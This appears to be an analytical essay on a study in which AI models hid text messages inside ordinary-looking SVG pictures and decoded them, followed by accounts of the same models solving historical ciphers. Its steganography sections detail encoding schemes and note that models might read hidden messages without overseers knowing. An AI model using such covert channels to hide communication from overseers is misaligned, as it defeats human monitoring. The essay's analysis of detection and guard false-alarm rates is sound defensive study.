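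### Tilted objects and coded colours

The other four families account for the remaining 17 pictures. They include codes that use the tilt of objects and codes that use their colours.

In a tilt code, the angle of each object stands for a letter. SVG has an instruction that rotates a shape by any number of degrees, so this takes hardly more typing than setting a height. Suppose Fable draws leaves blowing across a lawn and rotates each one by 10 degrees for A, 20 for B, and so on. The leaves for "LAKE" would be at 120, 10, 110 and 50 degrees.

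Each leaf would need a visible stem, because a leaf with two identical ends looks the same after half a turn. Without a stem, a reader couldn't tell an A at 10 degrees from an S at 190.

Few things can point in any direction, as leaves can. The mast of a sailing boat might lean 13 degrees to either side without looking strange, which leaves only about one degree for each letter of the alphabet. If the mast is 50 pixels tall in the screenshot, one degree moves its tip by less than a pixel. Fable can vary the heights of buildings much more, because people are used to seeing a tower next to a small house.

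The colour code is the hardest to read by eye. Computers store text as numbers, and the usual standard, UTF-8, gives the capital letters A to Z the numbers 65 to 90. SVG describes a colour with three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. With this code, Fable used the letters' UTF-8 numbers as the colour values that fill its shapes.

A simple version would paint each shape a grey whose three colour numbers all equal the letter's number. "LAKE" would be four shapes with greys of 76, 65, 75 and 69. The L and the K differ by one step on a scale of 255, which nobody would see. All the capital letters fall within a narrow range of dark greys, so the shapes could pass for pebbles or roof tiles.

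With the right tools, a model can easily read these numbers exactly from a clean screenshot. The hard part is probably thinking to look, since slightly different greys don't obviously stand for letters. A new session of Fable decoded the other four pictures that illustrate the families, but not this one.

The code is also fragile. Some image formats save space by altering colours slightly, which can turn an L into a K without any visible change. These alterations would barely affect the height of a building.

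### Astra's Morse code and acrostics

On the same task, Astra favoured other techniques, including Morse code and acrostics. Dellinger gives no counts, so the preference could have been slight or nearly total, and Astra may also have used heights in some pictures.

A picture can carry Morse code in any row of objects that come in two kinds, one for dots and one for dashes. Lit windows would work well. Suppose each floor of a tower has space for four windows, because no letter needs more than four marks. A narrow lit window is a dot, a wide lit window is a dash, and any windows left over stay dark. The tower for "LAKE" has four floors, which the reader takes from the top down:

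| Letter | First window | Second window | Third window | Fourth window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | narrow | wide | narrow | narrow |
| A | narrow | wide | dark | dark |
| K | wide | narrow | wide | dark |
| E | narrow | dark | dark | dark |

The picture needs no gaps between letters, because every letter has a floor to itself.

The moonshine sentence would fit into a small city this way, with one building for each word. From left to right, the buildings would have 3, 7, 4, 2, 3, 9 and 6 floors, and 80 of their 136 windows would be lit. Someone who knew Fable's habits might count the floors instead of looking at the windows. Taking one floor as A, two as B and so on, they would get "CGDBCIF", which only lists the word lengths.

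Two night skylines can look very similar but have to be decoded in completely different ways. Most letters in Morse code take several marks, unlike in all five of Fable's families, where a letter takes a single visual element.

An acrostic spells its message with the first letters of words or lines. The easiest way to put one into a picture is to include some writing, such as shop signs or book titles. A picture without writing can use objects instead. A moon, an owl, an oak and a nest, in that order, spell "MOON".

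The reader has to give the objects the same names as the artist did. Someone who calls the oak a tree gets "MOTN", and a Spanish speaker who sees *luna*, *búho*, *roble* and *nido* gets "LBRN". Written signs avoid this problem, and they survive blurring and compression as long as the words stay legible. But people tend to read any text in a picture, and an odd choice of shop names might make them curious.

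Acrostics may suit a language model better than a code that relies on comparing the heights of forty buildings, because they need no measuring. But they need a word or an object for every letter. The moonshine sentence would take 34, and a street with 34 legible shop signs is hard to draw well.

### Why Fable might prefer heights

Kezin and colleagues call it surprising that Fable converged on so few styles. Several hypotheses might explain this, but each is hard to reconcile with some of the results.

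Heights may be easy for a model to get right without seeing the picture. In *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Zieminski (2026) tested the next version of Fable on seven design tasks and found it best at "anything a grid can describe", such as posters, icons and charts. Zieminski also noticed that it writes a drawing's coordinates without seeing the result, and that showing it one screenshot fixes most of its mistakes.

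A skyline suits a model that works like this because it is almost a bar chart. Each building has its own strip of ground, so Fable can change one height without affecting the neighbouring buildings. If the letters were in the widths, a wider building would push all the later ones to the right, and if they were in the tilts, an object could run into the one beside it.

Zieminski's tests are one person's experience with a newer model, so they are weak evidence about the fifty pictures. The hypothesis also predicts that Fable would often use colours, which are even easier to set because changing a colour can't make two shapes collide. But two thirds of the pictures use height. Perhaps Fable also considered how hard a colour is for the reader to notice. If heights are easy for Fable to set, they should also be easy for Astra.

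Another hypothesis is that Fable learned the habit from puzzles. Puzzle books and escape rooms often number the letters from 1 for A to 26 for Z, and a model's vast training data must include many such codes. This would explain why Fable keeps the letters in alphabetical order, but not why it turns the numbers into heights. Morse code and acrostics are common in puzzles too, so the hypothesis fits Astra's choices at least as well as Fable's.

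The models probably drew some of the skylines because they were asked for an ordinary-looking picture. Buildings in a row can vary widely in height without looking strange, unlike fence posts. A night skyline also needs little detail, because a dark outline with a few lit windows looks finished.

Fable might choose the scene before the code. If it tends to draw a night skyline when asked for an ordinary picture, it would then need somewhere in the skyline to put the message, and the heights of the buildings are an obvious place. Researchers could check this by asking for fifty ordinary-looking pictures with no message. If about half were night skylines, that tendency would explain much of Fable's preference for hiding messages in building heights.

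The ten other height pictures count against this idea, at least as a full explanation, because Fable kept the code in them but changed the scenery.

Astra had the same task, so the wording of the request can't fully explain the difference between the models either. Differences in how the two companies trained them probably matter, but without counts for Astra it is hard to tell how large the difference is. Two models are also too few to show whether Fable's preference is unusual. If eight out of ten models given the same fifty messages drew skylines, Astra's choice would be the unusual one.

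Small changes to the prompt could help distinguish between some of these hypotheses. If researchers removed the words "ordinary-looking", Fable could draw a bar chart or an abstract pattern instead. If it still drew skylines, the request for an ordinary scene would matter less than it seems. Researchers could also ask for a beach at noon. If Fable then drew a row of parasols of different heights, that would show that the code doesn't depend on the city.

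Researchers could also lower Fable's reasoning effort. Fable could think for a long time about each picture, and it may have considered several codes before choosing one it expected a reader to find. With less time to think, it might use the first code it thought of. If that code also used height, the preference would look more like a habit than a considered choice.

A prompt that mentioned an inspector might change the results even more. Fable only had to make the picture look ordinary, and a skyline looks ordinary to a casual viewer. If the prompt warned that a suspicious person would measure everything in the picture, Fable might scramble the message before drawing it, or encode it in something less obvious than the heights.

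### Longer messages and other alphabets

The skyline also depends on short messages. In a picture 800 dots wide, a message of forty characters leaves 20 dots for each building. Two hundred characters would leave only four, and the result would no longer look much like a city. Fable could fit more buildings by drawing several rows, one behind the other, but every roof would have to stay visible.

For a long enough message, a code that packs more letters into each shape becomes attractive. A colour consists of three numbers, each of which can encode a letter, so 67 coloured shapes could hold all two hundred characters. Fable would have to stop using a separate visual element for each letter.

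The language of the message also matters. Heights work for English because it needs only 27 levels, few enough for a reader to tell apart in a picture of ordinary size. Chinese has thousands of characters, so a city with a different height for each would need towers far taller than the picture.

Colours could encode Chinese easily, because UTF-8 uses three numbers for most Chinese characters and SVG uses three for a colour. The character for "star", for example, has the numbers 230, 152 and 159, which a browser would draw as a dusty pink. Given a Chinese sentence to hide, Fable might switch to colours, or it might spell the pronunciation in Latin letters and draw its usual city.

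## How often the models could read the hidden messages

Fable read 39 of its own 50 pictures (78 percent), and Astra read 44 of the same 50 (88 percent). There are far too many possible short messages for either model to have guessed even one correctly, so both can clearly decode pictures like these. It is much less certain that Astra does it better, or that either model would do it without a hint.

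### What the readers had to work with

Kezin and colleagues used a new session of Fable to read the pictures, because the session that drew a picture had the message in its instructions and could have repeated it. They also withheld the SVG text, which would have given the reader every height as an exact number.

The readers had Python, and a short program is a big help with a skyline. It can go down each column of pixels until the sky ends and record the height of the roof there. A picture 800 pixels wide gives 800 heights, with long runs of the same number. Each run is one roof, which stands for one letter.

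The model still has to decide what to measure and whether the result makes sense. If the buildings stand wall to wall, the two Os in "MOONSHINE" have adjoining roofs of equal height, which form a single run. A program that counts each run as one letter then returns "MONSHINE". To correct this, the model has to notice that this run is twice as wide as the others, or that the word is misspelt.

Both decoding rates come from models that had tools, including Python. Repeating the test without Python would show how much the decoding depended on it.

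### Whether Astra reads better than Fable

Fifty pictures are a small sample. If Fable drew thousands more for similar messages, it would probably decode between 65 and 87 percent of them, and Astra between 76 and 94 percent. These ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated with a method that gives a range including the true rate about 95 times in 100.

The two ranges overlap, but that doesn't settle which model is better. Both models were given the same pictures, so it is better to compare their results on each one. This comparison depends only on the pictures that one model could read and the other couldn't.

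If Astra and Fable were equally good, each picture that only one of them read would be equally likely to have been read by either, like a coin toss. Astra read five more pictures than Fable overall. The evidence for Astra being better would be strongest if it read five pictures that Fable couldn't and Fable read none that Astra couldn't. Five tosses of a fair coin have a 1 in 16 chance of all landing the same way, so the p-value would be 0.0625. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference established.

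Any other split of the fifty pictures is worse for Astra. Here are some of the splits that would produce scores of 39 and 44:

| Both read | Only Astra read | Only Fable read | Neither read | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 37 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 35 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 33 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 |

The scores therefore don't establish whether Astra reads these pictures better than Fable does, though Astra is more likely to be the better reader. With the split in the last row, the data would fit anything from a lead of about 6 percentage points for Fable to a lead of about 26 points for Astra.

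A different result on one picture could have made the gap between Astra and Fable statistically significant. If Astra had read 45 pictures, including every one that Fable read, the p-value would have been 0.03, which is below the usual threshold. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on whether the result passes that threshold.

If the proportions in the last row held in a larger test of 200 pictures, 44 would favour Astra and 24 would favour Fable, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.02).

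Showing each picture to each model several times would also help. Dellinger counts fifty trials, which suggests one attempt per picture, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Astra may have failed on six pictures that it can never read, or it may have failed by chance on pictures that it reads most of the time. Ten attempts at each picture would show which.

Fable ran at its maximum reasoning effort, but Dellinger doesn't give Astra's setting. If Astra had less time to reason, its score understates what it can do.

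Clubic's short summary of Loupia's article is more careful than the headlines. It says only that Astra deciphered most of the pictures. The data easily support that claim for both Astra and Fable.

The table also shows how many hidden messages a security team might catch by using both models. In the first row, Fable reads none of the pictures that Astra missed, so the total stays at 44. In the last row, the two models together read all 50. A team with access to both could find out which row is closer to the truth by comparing which pictures each model failed to read.

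### Why the readers missed some pictures

The overall scores put limits on how well each model did with heights, the code in 33 of the fifty pictures. Fable failed on 11 pictures, and at least one of those failures, the picture with UTF-8 fill colours, was outside the height family. So it failed on at most ten height pictures. Astra failed on six pictures in all. The possible scores are:

| Reader | Height pictures read, out of 33 | Other pictures read, out of 17 |
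|---|---|---|
| Fable | 23 to 33 | 6 to 16 |
| Astra | 27 to 33 | 11 to 17 |

Even in the worst case, Fable read about 70 percent of the height pictures and Astra about 82 percent. The limits for the other families are too wide to be very useful, since Fable may have read anywhere from about a third of those pictures to nearly all of them.

One fill-colour picture isn't enough to show that Fable can't read colour codes. Even if Fable could read such a code half the time, it would have a 50% chance of failing on a single picture.

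One good reason to still expect trouble with colours is that the order of the letters may be unclear. Buildings stand in a row, so a reader naturally goes from left to right, but coloured pebbles on a beach have no obvious order. A reader could recover every letter correctly and still put them in the wrong order.

Transparency is another possible cause, because the browser mixes the colour of a partly see-through SVG shape with whatever lies behind it. If Fable paints a shape with a grey of 76, for L, and makes it 90 percent opaque on a black background, the screenshot shows a grey of about 68, which is D. The right number is still in the SVG file, which the reader never sees.

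Some failures may have come from Fable's mistakes in drawing the pictures. If Fable left out a letter or drew one building in front of another, no reader could have recovered the full message. Astra read 44 of the 50 pictures, so at most six were unreadable, and at least five of Fable's 11 failures were on pictures that Astra could read.

The researchers could check the remaining cases without a model. They have the SVG files and the original messages, so they can apply each picture's rule to the numbers in its file. If the message comes out wrong, Fable made a mistake in drawing the picture. If it comes out right, they can apply the same rule to the screenshot to see whether the letters can still be recovered.

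A reader can also fail by a very small margin. If every message has forty characters and a reader gets each one right 99.4 percent of the time, independently of the others, it reads about 79 percent of the messages without a mistake. At 99.7 percent accuracy per character, it reads about 89 percent without a mistake. On these assumptions, a difference of three characters in a thousand could explain the whole gap between Fable and Astra.

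Real mistakes are less regular than the calculation assumes. A reader that picks the wrong rule loses every letter at once, and a reader that knows English can repair a typo. But the calculation shows why the scoring matters. Two judges could give the same answers quite different scores if only one accepts "SHE MONSTER" as a successful reading.

Longer messages would be harder to read without a mistake. At 99 percent accuracy per character, a reader gets a ten-character message completely right about 90 percent of the time, but a forty-character message about 67 percent of the time. So a model's decoding rate on fifty short messages is a poor guide to how well it would read a page of text.

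### Reading a picture as a list of numbers

Astra may be able to do some of this work without Python. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) tested how it handles a picture that isn't given to it as an image.

A model that accepts images normally has an encoder, which turns the image into the same kind of internal numbers that the model uses for text. Eam and Skye bypassed the encoder to test whether it is the only part of the model that can "see".

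They shrank a picture of a playing card from Wikipedia, the jack of spades, to 100 by 150 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the card became a list of 45,000 numbers in a text file. They left out the header, the part of an image file that gives its width and height. They then asked Astra to read the file and tell them what it was, using no tools except those it needed to open the file. They never mentioned a playing card.

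Astra recognised the numbers as image data. When Eam and Skye asked what the image might be, its best guess was a playing card, "probably the Jack of Spades". It described a white background, a rounded grey border, black markings in the corners and a coloured figure repeated upside down in the lower half. It said it was more confident that the image showed a playing card than it was about the rank and suit.

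This is impressive because Astra wasn't given the picture's width. In a picture 100 pixels wide, each row takes up 300 numbers, so the pixel directly below another one comes 300 numbers later in the list. Someone who assumes the wrong width gets a slanted mess. A model might also try 100 by default, so Eam and Skye repeated the test with the picture squeezed to 94 pixels wide. Assuming a width of 100 would then have shifted each row about six pixels from the one above. Astra again guessed the jack of spades.

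You can work out the width from the list. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the list matches itself most closely when you shift it by exactly one row. Astra may have done something like this internally, but its answers don't show how it found the width.

The card is also an unusually easy picture to identify. A court card looks nearly the same after half a turn, so its list of pixels is nearly the same forwards and backwards, whatever the picture's width. Astra could have detected the upside-down figure without arranging the numbers into rows. The colours, mostly white with some black, red, blue and yellow, suggest a playing card, and a model that guesses it is a card can describe the rounded border without finding it in the pixels.

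Naming the exact card is also less remarkable than it looks, because a random guess among the six black court cards in a pack would be right one time in six. The squeezed version showed the same card, so the second answer isn't an independent success. Astra may have seen the image in training, since it comes from Wikipedia.

Recognising a familiar object is a different skill from locating forty small stars. If the star picture were 800 by 600 pixels, its list would have 1.44 million numbers, 32 times as many as the card's. The reader would have to place each star to within a couple of pixels, and it couldn't use its memory of other pictures to fill in an unfamiliar sentence. The card test therefore makes it more plausible that Astra could read a hidden message without Python, but it is far from proof. A more direct test would use a small star picture with a short message, in the same kind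 of text file.

Eam and Skye got the idea from a blog post whose author reported that Astra drew the maze of a small Pacman game after looking only at the weights of a neural network that could play it. Weights are the numbers that a network acquires in training.

Eam and Skye worry that a model like Astra can do a lot of computation that nobody can easily monitor. A model that uses Python to read a hidden message leaves behind a program that finds stars and measures their heights, so anyone who checks its work can see what it was doing. A model that did the same work internally might leave only its answer. If it kept the answer to itself, an overseer might not know that it had read anything.

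### Whether a model would notice without a hint

Both readers had a hint, but the two accounts of it differ slightly. Kezin and colleagues describe a question that could be answered "no", while Dellinger describes an instruction that suggests there is something to find. A single prompt could fit both descriptions, for example "Look for a hidden message in this picture. If there is one, what is it?"

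The difference could still affect the scores. When the first rule it tries gives nonsense, a model that doubts there is a message may stop and report that there isn't one, instead of trying another rule as it would if it were sure. Some of Fable's 11 failures could have happened this way, and a firmer instruction might have prevented them.

An ordinary user gives no such hint. They might upload a picture of a lake to get a caption or find out where it is. The model would have no reason to measure the stars, and doing so would be wasted effort for almost every picture. Without a hint, I expect the decoding rate would be far below 78 percent.

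That fits the informal trial in which an X user needed leading prompts to get Fable and Astra to read the star picture's message. But Dellinger doesn't quote the prompts, and "leading" could mean anything from "Is there something odd about this picture?" to "What do the heights of the stars spell?", which reveals most of the code.

The user may also have worked under worse conditions than the researchers. A copy of the picture from a social network may be smaller than the original, and an ordinary chat may use less reasoning effort or no Python. Any of these could make a model miss a message it would have found in the study.

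User posts are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to post about a model that missed a famous message than about one that found it straight away. Even if a model noticed the message in nine out of ten such pictures, some users would still see it fail and could post about it.

Trials with the star picture can also overstate how well a model reads it. The hidden sentence has been on the open web since 21 October, so a model that can search the web might find the answer without measuring the stars. Anyone who repeats the study with a later model, such as Fable 5.2, should use new pictures and messages.

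Researchers could easily run a proper test of whether a model notices hidden messages. They could give it fifty new pictures that each contain one, ask only for a caption, and count how many captions mention a message. If none did, they could be fairly confident that the model notices the message in fewer than about 6 percent of such pictures.

It is hard to tell whether a model noticed something, because it might not mention it. Someone who asks for a caption hasn't asked about the spacing of the stars, and most people want a short, pleasant caption. The researchers could then ask whether anything in the picture seemed unusual, but that question would be a hint. They could also read the model's written reasoning, though the card test suggests that this wouldn't reveal everything.

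### False alarms

A model that looks for messages can also report one in a picture that has none. The scores of 39 and 44 don't measure how often this happens, because all fifty pictures contained a message. A model that answered "yes" for every picture would be right about whether each of those fifty contained one.

This doesn't make the two scores less impressive, since the readers had to produce the message and not just detect it. But it matters to anyone who wants to use a model to guard against hidden messages.

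Suppose a company checks 100,000 pictures, and one in every 1,000 contains a hidden message. The guard catches 88 percent of those, which is Astra's rate in the study, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the pictures without one. The one in 1,000 and the 5 percent are invented for this example. The guard would catch 88 of the 100 hidden messages but also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

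If an employee needed five minutes to check each false alarm, checking them all would take about ten working weeks. By the end, the employee might well have stopped taking the alarms seriously.

The result depends heavily on how common hidden messages are and on the rate of false alarms, as these examples for 100,000 pictures show:

| Pictures with a message | False-alarm rate | Messages caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
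|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 44,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 8,800 | 4,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 88 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |

The choice between Fable and Astra hardly matters here. With Fable's rate of 78 percent in the third row, 1.5 percent of alarms would be real instead of 1.7 percent. The company would gain far more from a guard that rarely raises false alarms.

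It could also have a second model check every alarm. If that model had the same rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, about 24 percent of the remaining alarms would be real, but 23 out of 100 messages would be missed instead of 12. In practice, both models may well misjudge the same pictures, and the improvement would then be smaller.

Codes like Fable's allow a much better check. The company can require the guard to give the rule and the message with each alarm, and a simple program can then apply the rule to the picture. If forty stars produce a good English sentence, the alarm is almost certainly real. The company can ignore the alarm if the program gets gibberish, without taking up anyone's time.

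Very short messages are the exception, because a short word can easily appear by chance. English has roughly a thousand three-letter words, including obscure ones, and there are 17,576 possible three-letter combinations, so three random letters form a word about 6 percent of the time. A reader that tries a dozen rules on three buildings with no hidden message has about an even chance of finding a word, and a model looking for a secret message might report it as one.

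To measure the false-alarm rate, researchers need to test pictures without messages, and fifty wouldn't be enough. A guard with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would still have about an 8 percent chance of checking fifty such pictures without a false alarm. To be confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, researchers would need to test about 3,000 of them and get no false alarms.

Those pictures should also come from Fable, and many should be night skylines. Otherwise a guard could do well by treating every skyline as suspicious, and it would then fail on ordinary pictures of cities.

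## Old ciphers solved by the same two models

Between August and October 2026, Fable and Astra also solved four old ciphers, two each, that people had failed to read for a century or more. These ciphers test whether a model can recover a rule that nobody gave it. As far as anyone knows, no solution existed for a model to have memorised. The ciphers don't test whether a model would notice a hidden message, because the texts were obviously secret messages.

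The first cipher solved was the Cyphral Distich, a two-line verse written entirely in numbers. It is at the end of *Logopandecteision*, a 1653 book by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Fable solved it for Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Fable took 44 minutes and used 176,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

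### Sixty-four numbers and thirty-two petitions

The cipher follows 32 short petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations, and each of its two lines has 32 numbers. Urquhart also praises the number 32. The poem printed with the cipher promises honest readers "his own heart's wishes", and many of the petitions end with words that describe them as a wish or a desire. Fable concluded that the petitions were the key.

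The first number in a line points to a word in the first petition, the second number to a word in the second petition, and so on. The first letter of that word is the next letter of the message. The cipher begins with 5, so you count to the fifth word of the first petition, which starts with O. The next number is 3, and the third word of the second petition starts with G. Both lines use the same 32 petitions:

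| Petition | First line | Letter | Second line | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | O | 25 | M |
| 2 | 3 | G | 15 | A |
| 3 | 27 | O | 13 | K |
| 4 | 38 | D | 6 | E |

The whole first line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and". The second line asks God to "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

Every T in the star picture is at the same height, but Urquhart's numbers have no fixed meaning. The number 3 appears six times, standing for G, R, E, O, A and L. In the second line, the run 20, 20, 49, 20, 20 is the "UPREM" of "SUPREME". Codebreakers often start by counting how often each sign appears, but here that is almost no help in identifying the letters.

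Judging by the size of the numbers, Urquhart usually took one of the first suitable words he came to. Many English words start with T, and the three Ts in the message have the numbers 1, 1 and 5. Few start with K, and the K of "KING" has the highest number in the cipher, 70.

The rhyme doesn't show in the numbers either. Both lines end with the letters A, N and D, but Urquhart took them from different words in the last three petitions. He used words 3, 16 and 6 for the first line and words 11, 32 and 42 for the second.

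Jaff notes that the Latin phrase "hinc inde" has to count as one word, or the number for one letter points to the wrong place.

### How close people had come

Klaus Schmeh, who writes about historical ciphers, included Urquhart's in ScienceBlogs' *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017). He suspected that it used a nomenclator, a table that gives each letter and some common words their own numbers. Jaff thinks earlier solvers failed because they missed an easy clue, but the comments under ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2019) show that some of them came quite close.

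A reader called Narga used the numbers to pick letters from a Latin text printed below the cipher. The first eight letters spelled "ARS TENET", Latin for "art holds", but the rest was near-Latin that nobody could read. Another reader pointed out that the Latin text has 70 letters, the same as the highest number in the cipher. Narga was right to look for the key on the printed page, but used the wrong text and counted letters instead of words.

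A third reader, Davidsch, quoted Urquhart's remark about the number 32 but took it as a hint to subtract something from the numbers in the second line.

Fable may have had help from this discussion. It lists the page as a source in its notes on another of Urquhart's ciphers, though Jaff doesn't say whether Fable read it before solving the Distich. Even if it did, none of the commenters had found that the number 32 linked the two lines to the petitions, so Fable still had to work that out.

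Jaff mainly set the task. Jaff asked Fable to find and solve an unsolved cipher, encouraged it, and told it to read about the hard mathematics it had already done. Jaff also told it to avoid ciphers that could have many plausible answers, as well as the hardest ones, such as the unsolved last part of Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters. Fable looked at several ciphers before choosing this one. Jaff gave no further help during the 44 minutes.

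### A longer poem that needed repairs

Fable then solved Urquhart's Cyphral Octastich, an eight-line poem from his book *The Jewel* (1652). It has 285 numbers, including those for a ten-letter ending that Urquhart called a decagram. The rule is almost the same, but the first number now points to a word on page 1 of the book, the second to a word on page 2, and so on. The poem is another prayer for Charles II, and the decagram reads "Amen, so be it".

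People working from the ScienceBlogs transcription had little chance of finding this. It has only 272 numbers, with eight fewer in the second line and five fewer in the sixth than Fable's solution, so even someone who guessed the right rule would soon have been looking at the wrong pages.

Fable's solution isn't perfect. The fourth line has "IRSH" where you would expect "IRISH", which could be a slip or a deliberate shortening to fit the metre. In the fifth line, nine letters come out as "CONERTHTO", which Fable couldn't make sense of.

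Right after that gap, the rule needs a correction, because every number from the 159th onwards points one page earlier than it should. Page 158 supplies both the T and the H of "THIS". The correction is less arbitrary than it looks, since the book has 284 numbered pages and the cipher has 285 numbers, so a writer who went through it page by page would have had to use one page twice. The printer could also have repeated a number by mistake.

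Some of the word counts also need adjustment. Fable checked 275 readable letters against a transcription of the book. For 231 of them, the number led exactly to the first word on the page that starts with the right letter. The other 44 were off by one to three words, which Fable attributed to things like hyphenated words and an untranscribed Greek phrase. Those 44 are weaker evidence, because a search a few words either way will often find the right letter by chance.

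The 231 exact matches are very strong evidence. Someone with enough freedom to adjust a false solution might get the right letters from it, but there would be no reason for the numbers to keep pointing to the *first* word with each letter.

### Astra and the 1918 radio message

Astra's two solutions started from much more information about the key. The blogger prinz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, presents a message that the Germans transmitted on 27 November 1918, using a cipher called ADFGVX. The cipher starts with a grid of letters and digits. Suppose the key word for the grid is "WINTER". You write the key word first, then the digits, then the rest of the alphabet:

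| | A | D | F | G | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | W | I | N | T | E | R |
| **D** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **F** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | A | B |
| **G** | C | D | F | G | H | J |
| **V** | K | L | M | O | P | Q |
| **X** | S | U | V | X | Y | Z |

Each character becomes two letters, one for its row and one for its column. S is in row X and column A, so it becomes XA. The word "STAR" becomes XA AG FV AX.

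The sender then scrambles these letters. Suppose the key word for this step is "SKY". You write the eight letters in rows beneath it:

| S | K | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | A | A |
| G | F | V |
| A | X | |

You then read down the columns in the alphabetical order of their headings (K, S, Y) and send the result, AFXXGAAV. The X and A that stood for S are no longer next to each other, so counting pairs of letters doesn't help an eavesdropper.

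The 1918 message has 170 letters, which stand for 85 characters. Astra used "TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG", German for "troop movement", as the key for both steps. With that key, the 135th and 108th letters of the message form the first pair, AV, which stands for E. The full text reports that an English cruiser has arrived at Sevastopol and that an Allied squadron will follow on the 26th.

Astra solved this message with a known method and a published key. Codebreakers had already read hundreds of messages in the same cipher, and the key was in a book by J. Rives Childs on German military ciphers. But the Germans supposedly started using this key on 9 December, twelve days after this message. Astra suggested that this was why nobody had solved the message. A program that tried every published key and ignored the dates could also have solved it.

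prinz explains the decoding step by step but doesn't describe the prompts, so it is hard to tell how much guidance Astra had.

### The letter to Marmont

The other message is a letter from spring 1809, sent from the headquarters of Eugène de Beauharnais, Napoleon's stepson, to Auguste de Marmont, a French general in what is now Croatia. According to WinFuture's *Code-Knacker* (2026), Astra worked from one scan in a 1969 French military magazine. The scan shows a line of ordinary text and 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented symbols.

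Astra counted about 1,300 signs of 155 different kinds. Part of the key was already known, and Astra wrote a program to try meanings for the remaining signs and compare the results with normal French. The letter was readable after about six hours. Written just before the war with Austria, it tells Marmont where the French and allied armies are and urges him not to be intimidated by "a pile of rabble". Printed versions of Napoleon's orders had contained a gap at this point since 1865.

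WinFuture credits Astra with almost all the work. The developer Carter Church published the detailed account of it. The partial key gave Astra a big advantage over someone starting with 155 unknown signs, but Astra still had to read the handwriting and fill in the missing meanings.

### Checking a solution without an answer

Kezin and colleagues knew what Fable had hidden in each picture, so they could compare the models' answers with it. A solution to Urquhart's cipher can't be checked this way because nobody can ask him what he meant.

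Readable text alone doesn't show that a cipher has been solved. In 2023, a ScienceBlogs reader posted a "solution" to Urquhart's ciphers that runs to six verses of readable English and begins "take a bit of cheese, a little red wine". It came with no rule connecting it to the numbers, so it is worthless as a decipherment.

A real solution needs a key that works throughout, with few exceptions. Narga's key produced eight good letters and then failed. Fable's rule for the Distich produces all 64 letters, with one doubtful word count, and both lines end where the rhyme does. Astra's key for the radio message gives 85 characters of German with two obvious errors: "EINLIEG" should be "einlief" ("arrived"), and a date appears as "S4".

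The Marmont letter is harder to judge because Astra had to work out part of the key from the message itself. Each sign appears about eight times on average, and a wrong meaning for a common sign would spoil many words. But a sign that appears only once could have almost any meaning that fits the sentence. Any names of people or places that depend on such signs deserve the most suspicion.

Historical records can provide another check. Astra looked up the log of HMS Canterbury, an English cruiser, and found that the ship reached Sevastopol on 24 November 1918 and that an Allied squadron arrived on the 26th. This strongly supports the solution, because the key had already fixed the place and the second date. The log also suggests that "S4" should be "24".

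Astra's reading of the Marmont letter fits what historians know about 1809, but Astra also has a lot of historical knowledge. If it used that knowledge to choose between possible readings, that would partly explain the agreement. A deciphered copy in an archive would be much better evidence that the reading is correct.

The prayer also fits Urquhart's life. He was a royalist, and England was a republic when he published it. In the last part of *Logopandecteision*, he openly asks the "Supreme Authority" for help with his creditors, so he had a good reason not to print a prayer for the exiled king in plain English a few pages later. This is much weaker evidence than the rule, because anyone inventing a solution would probably have made it royalist too.

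Independent checks have mostly supported Fable. Some early comments on Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) were sceptical, partly because the British Library's copy of *Logopandecteision* reportedly doesn't contain the Distich. The commenter kjfriedo then found that the National Library of Scotland has a 1653 copy that does. kjfriedo also reproduced Fable's rule for the Distich using the 1834 edition.

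For the Octastich, kjfriedo checked the hardest passage against scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and got the same nine letters, "CONERTHTO", so Fable reported what the rule gave instead of making up something readable. The scans also support the one-page shift, although its first letter depends on how you count a word split between two lines.

Another commenter suggested that "Conerth" was a family name. My guess is "CONTRAR TO", where "contrar" is an old Scots form of "contrary". It fits the sentence and six of the nine letters. But if you can change three letters out of nine, you can probably find several other phrases that fit, so neither suggestion is worth much without another source.

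In September, kjfriedo still wanted someone to check all 285 numbers against the printed book. David Oranchak, who helped solve one of the Zodiac Killer's ciphers in 2020, wrote on Schneier on Security in November that both of Fable's solutions appear to be correct. He also published a video showing how to verify them.

### Why four successes don't give a success rate

People rarely write about the old ciphers a model fails to solve, so the same stories would have appeared if enthusiasts had tried a thousand ciphers and solved only these four. Jaff had spent months trying to get other models to solve one, without a verified success, and steered Fable away from the hardest. Jaff also thinks other leading models might have solved the Distich, because the clue is so simple.

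The picture study does give a success rate, 39 out of 50 for Fable and 44 for Astra, but mostly for easier codes. The star picture contains everything you need to read it except the alphabet. Nobody could read the Distich from its numbers alone, so Fable had to realise that the key was in the pages before it. The Distich is therefore better evidence than any of the known picture codes that Fable can find an unfamiliar rule, though it is only one example. Astra's two solutions are better evidence of skill at applying and completing keys that people had already found.

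To combine the advantages of both kinds of evidence, researchers could ask people to write fifty new ciphers, each with its key somewhere in an old book, and keep the answers offline. They could then give a model the books and the ciphers, but not the rules, and count its failures as well as its successes.

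## Other hidden messages made with neural networks

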